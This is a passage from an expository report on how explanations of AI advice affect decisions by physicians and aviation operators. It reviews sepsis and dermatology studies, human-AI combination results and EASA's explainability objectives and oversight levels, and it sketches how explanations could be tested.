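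The program was right more often when the sources supported it, so their support was generally a useful sign. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already doubted his own answer may have read the source more favourably.

### Sepsis, where the right treatment is uncertain

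In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors have to reconsider the balance between the two every few hours, and they can't find out how the patient would have done on another treatment. In this respect, treating sepsis is more like deciding whether to divert a flight than diagnosing pneumonia is.

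*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) is a study of 24 intensive care clinicians using a treatment program called the AI Clinician. The program assigns each patient to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure, and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It learned from past patients which combinations were associated with better survival. The researchers chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

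The clinicians chose the program's treatment in about 42% of cases, whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. Explanations made the advice seem more useful but didn't make clinicians follow it more often. One display showed the five measurements that had most influenced how the program classified the patient's state, but didn't explain why that state called for fluids. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of a waste product in the blood would lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

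Seven clinicians ignored the program throughout. Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The largest group, twelve clinicians, adopted part of the advice, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might give the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or wait to see whether the fluids worked. A simple acceptance rate doesn't capture these decisions.

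Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for example by raising their legs to see how the circulation responded. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), by Shao Zhang, Yu and colleagues, presents a redesigned program for diagnosing sepsis that can help with this step. It forecasts how the patient's risk may develop, shows how uncertain the forecast is, and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. If the risk is 50% but one missing test result would move it to 20% or 80%, the doctor gains more from ordering that test than from an explanation of the 50%. Six clinicians tried the prototype, too few to establish whether it improves decisions.

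### Information as a prompt for thinking

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats each piece of AI information as a cue that may change how a doctor thinks, whether or not the doctor accepts a recommendation. The researchers observed six intensive care teams on rounds, then had 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud about four complex patients. The cues included unusual features of the case, predicted risks, and what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

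For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered them, compared with one of the six who worked without AI. Nine of the twelve prescribed them. Merely mentioning an option can therefore bring it to mind, which helps if the operator has overlooked a good one.

Explanations that listed unusual features made physicians look again at conflicting evidence, but those that listed typical features had no visible effect. Several participants wanted such prompts only after forming their own impression. When physicians learned that few colleagues had chosen their plan, some reconsidered it. This feedback can correct a mistake or discourage a good but uncommon decision. The researchers did not score the decisions, so they can't say which happened more often.

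### One recommendation did better than several options

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did score decisions. Five specialists rated every possible treatment for six difficult cases without seeing the AI's output. The researchers then randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice and counted how often they chose a top-rated treatment:

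| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did not do significantly better or worse with any format than when working alone. They did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, but not significantly better than with options to consider. The researchers had expected several options to work better than one, because they should leave doctors more room to think for themselves. Some doctors were frustrated by conflicting options with similar confidence, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would prefer to know what to do.

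Physicians given a single poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case and improve on the recommendation. They may be right, but the increase in neighbouring choices was not significant by itself in the cases with poor advice. With only six cases, the benefit may also depend on how close the program's mistakes happened to be to the best treatment. A pilot can't adjust a poor choice of airport in the same way, because the next airport on the map may be no better.

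Physicians also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than they would have alone, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. So the same group showed both adjustment and overreliance.

### When people and AI together do better than either

An AI system can improve a doctor's decisions and still perform better without the doctor. In the meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

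Newer medical results broadly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The table compares that trial with two of the 2026 experiments. The three studies use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | People without the AI | AI alone | Together |
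|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 16 points higher than people | 76% |
| Skin disease questions with cited sources | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult sepsis cases, one recommendation | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

The 87.5% follows from the published counts, which imply that the dermatology program was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. Physicians using a program scored higher than both the program alone and unaided physicians only in the sepsis experiment, where the program was worse than the physicians. Even there, their lead over unaided physicians was not significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar limit in a trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

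These comparisons favour the program in one respect, because a written case contains only what somebody has already collected and put into words, whereas a doctor at the bedside can notice how ill the patient looks.

### Is the advice cheap to check?

Fok and Weld (2024) propose a reason for such disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if it lets them verify the answer. An explanation may faithfully describe how the AI works and still give them no practical way to check the answer.

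Whether people use the explanation also depends on the effort involved. In simplified form, checking pays if:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check reveals 80% of the errors, and an error is as bad as losing an hour of work. Each check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of work. A ten-minute check isn't worth doing, but it becomes worthwhile if an explanation shortens it to two minutes. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a check is worth less than a minute, so even the two-minute check isn't worthwhile. A serious aviation accident is far worse than losing an hour of work, but people under pressure may not give such a rare event that much weight.

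Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used maze tasks in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

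The chest X-ray experiment shows that an explanation can be easy to check and still not help. A clinician could see at a glance that the colours lay outside the lungs, but this helped only if she understood what it implied. In the dermatology experiment, reading a cited passage was also fairly easy. But it showed only whether the source agreed with the program, not whether the program's answer was right for that patient, so it could increase confidence in a wrong answer.

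Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such measures cognitive forcing. In one version, people had to give their own answer first. Compared with ordinary explanations, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

The physicians in the dermatology experiment also had to answer before seeing the program's advice, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers for which the advice was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so nobody can say whether physicians would have made more of these errors if they hadn't answered first. Such errors are easy to count, though, because answering first left a record of what each physician thought before seeing the advice.

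### What carries over to aviation

Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Captains and senior controllers may therefore resist faulty advice better than novices, but an airline or control centre shouldn't assume that they will catch most of it. Pilots and controllers already train in simulators, where instructors could include wrong recommendations, though none of these medical experiments tested whether such practice helps.

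Time pressure makes the medical results harder to apply to aviation. The physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per decision, which is no longer than many crews have for a diversion. But the physicians were answering an online survey, while crews must also fly the aircraft and talk to controllers. Explanations that didn't help the physicians are unlikely to help in a busy cockpit, and pilots may not read even those that did.

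Feedback also differs between the aviation professions. A controller sees within minutes whether two aircraft stayed apart, but not whether another instruction would have been safer or shorter. A pilot who diverts to Hanover and lands safely learns little about how Berlin would have turned out. Doctors treating sepsis have the same difficulty, since a patient may recover despite a poor choice. Operators in these situations can't easily learn from experience when to trust a program, so they need practice cases whose options experts have already judged.

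The greatest difference between doctors and pilots is how far they can defer a decision. A doctor can give a small amount of fluid, watch the patient's response and then decide on more. One clinician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A pilot can't try out an airport, and every minute of waiting uses fuel. But when Hamburg closed, the crew had time to radio and ask whether Hanover still had room, much as a doctor might order a laboratory test. With a fire on board, they would have had to choose without that information.

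## What European aviation rules ask of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024) describes what EASA expects of explanations. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a program produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

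Issue 2 covers only programs that contain a machine learning model. The diversion assistant in the experiment with 32 pilots used a formula its designers tuned by hand, so the guidance would not cover it, however strongly it influenced the pilots. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning, language models and other forms of AI in later issues.

### From assistance to teaming

EASA classifies a program by what it does and how much authority the operator keeps:

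| Level | What the program does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Collects or analyses information | Full | Analysing how an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full | Recommending a diversion airport |
| 2A | Acts under the operator's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and can renegotiate who does what | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
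| 3A | Decides and acts, but the operator can step in after an alert | Limited | One person supervising many drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts without an operator | None | Fully autonomous flight |

Issue 2 sets objectives for Levels 1 and 2 only. EASA wants specific explanations for operators from Level 1B upwards and considers the existing display rules sufficient for Level 1A. This could leave a gap, because a program that highlights possible problems might count as Level 1A if it only organises information and recommends nothing. Yet in the diversion experiment, a red highlight on Berlin's slightly wet runway made one pilot uneasy about an airport he knew was fine.

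EASA lets ordinary decision support (Level 1B) show only some of the possible options, or even a single suggestion that the pilot can accept or amend. EASA wants only Level 2B programs to detect that the operator is following a poor plan and propose a better one with reasons. This is meant to counter cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution. The program should describe the outcome of each alternative in practical terms, such as time, workload or distance, and the operator must be able to reject the proposal.

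### Explanations for engineers and investigators

Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to know much more about a model's inner workings than a pilot does. For them, EASA suggests methods such as saliency maps, which it has considered mainly for image recognition. EASA also wants developers to build in an estimate of the model's confidence and a check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for.

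The program must also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and interactions with the operator before an accident. On an aircraft, this data must be stored in memory that can survive a crash. If the program had displayed a doubtful reason for its advice, investigators could use the recorded inputs to test whether that reason affected the advice.

### Ten objectives for the operator

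EASA numbers its objectives for operators EXP-10 to EXP-19. Suppose the captain over southern Germany, who has a passenger with a suspected heart attack, uses a program that ranks airports with a machine learning model. These invented examples show how the program or its developer might meet or fail each objective:

| Objective | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10: identify the need for explanation | The developer establishes that captains need reasons for the ranking but not for the distance | The developer adds the same general text to every output |
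| EXP-11: be clear and unambiguous | "Nuremberg is 8 minutes closer than Stuttgart" | "Nuremberg: time 8", which could mean the flying time or the difference |
| EXP-12: be relevant | "Ranked by flying time and weather. Hospitals not considered" | "Nuremberg resembles airports in the training data" |
| EXP-13: suit the level of detail to the task and user | One line in an emergency | Twenty weights in an emergency |
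| EXP-14: let users adjust the detail, if the display can be customised | The captain can choose short or full reasons beforehand | She can change the colours but not the length of the reasons |
| EXP-15: choose suitable timing | The main reason appears with the ranking | It appears after she has turned towards Nuremberg |
| EXP-16: give more on request | Selecting Munich shows why it ranked third | Selecting Munich repeats the reason for Nuremberg |
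| EXP-17: be valid | "8 minutes closer", when flying time decided the ranking | "Better cardiac care", when the program has no hospital data |
| EXP-18: train users to handle warnings | The manual tells crews to compare airports themselves when confidence is low | "Low confidence" appears, but no procedure covers it |
| EXP-19: warn of unsafe conditions in time | "Weather data one hour old: do not use ranking" | The program continues to rank airports without a warning |

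Relevance is the most demanding of these objectives. EASA counts an explanation as relevant only if the operator can use it to judge whether the program's decision is appropriate. It suggests that an explanation might include details such as the program's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight of each factor and the source of its data. A developer still has to find out which of these matters. On the flight to San Antonio, the detail that mattered was the program's assumption that the forecast was correct.

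### Detail, timing and validity

EASA advises shorter explanations when time is short, which fits what controllers have said in trials. It also suggests that people who trust a program may accept less detail. Developers should be careful with that suggestion, because people who trust a program may also check it less. They are even less likely to find an error if the display leaves out the data that would reveal it.

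An explanation can come before, during or after the program's decision. EASA counts what operators learn in training as a form of explanation, which it calls latent explainability. It sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time in time-critical situations. A display that gives only the answer, which all the experts in the ARTIMATION trial preferred, could therefore be acceptable in a conflict if training and later explanations covered what the display leaves out.

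Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) presented the guidelines in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* to EASA experts. The guidelines recommend giving controllers advice before they have decided what to do, whereas some pilots in the diversion experiment wanted the recommendation only after they had made up their minds. Either design could satisfy EXP-15, under which the developer should define when explanations appear but need not show that this timing leads to better decisions.

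EASA describes ways to meet the objectives on relevance, detail and timing, but none for EXP-17, the objective on validity. A strict assessor might require an explanation to reflect how the program produced its output, while a more lenient one might accept any true statement, even one about Nuremberg's cardiac care when the program took no account of hospitals.

### What applies in late 2026

Issue 2 isn't binding, though EASA can use it in individual certification projects. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Issue 2 initially excludes machine learning from the most safety-critical components.

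Existing aviation rules still apply, and they address cockpit displays more directly than controllers' equipment. Certification specification CS 25.1302 calls for the flight decks of large aeroplanes to prevent crew errors as far as possible and help crews manage those that still occur. EASA considers this specification a valid starting point for Level 1 programs. When an air traffic management provider changes its system, EU regulation requires a safety assessment that covers the effects on people. But EASA noted in 2024 that the regulation had no requirements for human factors in equipment design.

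EASA has begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. It published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, guidance, and methods of showing compliance that EASA would accept. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months.

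These specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). EASA's plan lists the regulations that the rulemaking may affect, including those on aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic management.

EASA also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. That September, EASA (2026) presented both NPA 2025-07 and the proposed Issue 3 to Asian and Pacific regulators, so the new specifications appear not to have become binding requirements by then.

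### The AI Act and the American approach

The EU's AI Act affects aircraft and air traffic management largely through aviation law. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight under Article 14. Under Article 108, the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response and hopes to extend the same framework to other parts of aviation.

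The Act's general duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The National Law Review reported the postponement in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The deadline for a cockpit assistant or a controller's conflict tool also depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also released draft guidance on AI. Keane and colleagues group it with British and European drafts that go beyond conventional software testing to consider, for example, whether an organisation is ready to use the technology. For the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the FAA relies on testing and pilots' compliance rather than explanations.

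### How a developer might argue its case

Keane and colleagues' assurance case shows how a developer might organise its evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a general claim to the evidence for it. Their main claim is that the simulator for Project Bluebird's air traffic agents is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses.

The researchers first define the terms of the claim, then divide it into narrower claims and list the evidence each would need. They also record their assumptions and why they chose particular measures. To support a claim about accuracy, for example, they could measure how often the simulator's predicted range of paths includes the path an aircraft actually flew. They would also have to decide how often is enough.

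EASA's objectives on data, training and testing guided much of the argument. Keane and colleagues left out the objectives on explainability and safety because they were assessing whether the simulator was realistic, not whether an operational tool was safe. They consider the simulator arguably a Level 1A system, while the agents fall between Levels 2 and 3. A developer could use the same structure for an explanation. An invented case for EXP-12 might look like this:

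- **Main claim:** captains can use the program's reasons to judge its choice of airport.
- **Context:** two-pilot crews have at least ten minutes to choose an airport for a medical diversion in Europe.
- **Narrower claims:** the reasons reflect what produced the ranking, and captains notice when the program has missed an important factor.
- **Evidence:** engineers change one input at a time to test the reasons, and crews respond to sound and faulty recommendations in a simulator.
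- **Assumption:** crews check recommendations about as carefully in the simulator as they would in service.

This structure makes it easier to see when evidence supports a different claim from the one it was meant to support. A questionnaire in which captains call the reasons clear would help with EXP-11, but it wouldn't show that captains notice when factors are missing.

### Clear reasons, poor decisions

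An explanation can meet EASA's objectives on clarity, detail, timing and validity without preventing a mistake. If the diversion assistant had used machine learning, for example, a short, faithful reason for recommending Hanover could have met them without revealing that the airport was filling up.

EASA's checks on a program's inputs might not reveal the problem either. They can detect an input outside its permitted range, but the assistant had no input for traffic. The developer would first have to recognise that many simultaneous diversions make the ranking unreliable, and then give the program a way to detect them.

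EASA addresses overreliance directly in Objective ET-02, which is for the developer to ensure that the program poses no risk of creating it. A developer could hardly meet this objective, because no experiment could establish that the risk is zero. An experiment could, however, estimate how often people follow faulty advice. In slides on NPA 2025-07, EASA appears to move overreliance from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives, where such an experiment would fit naturally.

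Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. The failure test in TAPAS was about taking over from automation that had stopped resolving conflicts. A test of explanations must also find out whether operators detect plausible but faulty advice, and whether their final decisions improve. It would need:

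- mostly sound recommendations, with some faulty ones, including cases in which the program lacks a relevant fact
- judgements of the possible decisions from experts who haven't seen the program's advice
- comparable groups of operators who work alone, with recommendations only, or with recommendations and explanations
- realistic time pressure and other duties
- a record of what each operator finally does, not only of whether they reject the advice

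The researchers would also have to weigh the consequences of different errors. Suppose they test 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are sound and 100 faulty, with these invented results:

| Display | Sound advice rejected | Faulty advice followed | Recommendations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 180 | 50 | 77% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 90 | 60 | 85% |

With the explanation, operators reject 90 fewer sound recommendations but follow ten more faulty ones, so overall accuracy rises by 8 percentage points. If following a faulty recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the explanation makes the overall outcome worse, even if operators rate it as clearer and more helpful.

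Such a test would need many more participants than most aviation trials have had. Suppose half of pilots follow a faulty recommendation when they see no explanation, and an explanation reduces this to 30%. If each pilot receives one faulty recommendation, researchers need about 93 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The diversion experiment had eight pilots. Researchers could use fewer pilots by giving each several faulty recommendations, but pilots who saw several errors in one session might become more suspicious than they would be in normal service.
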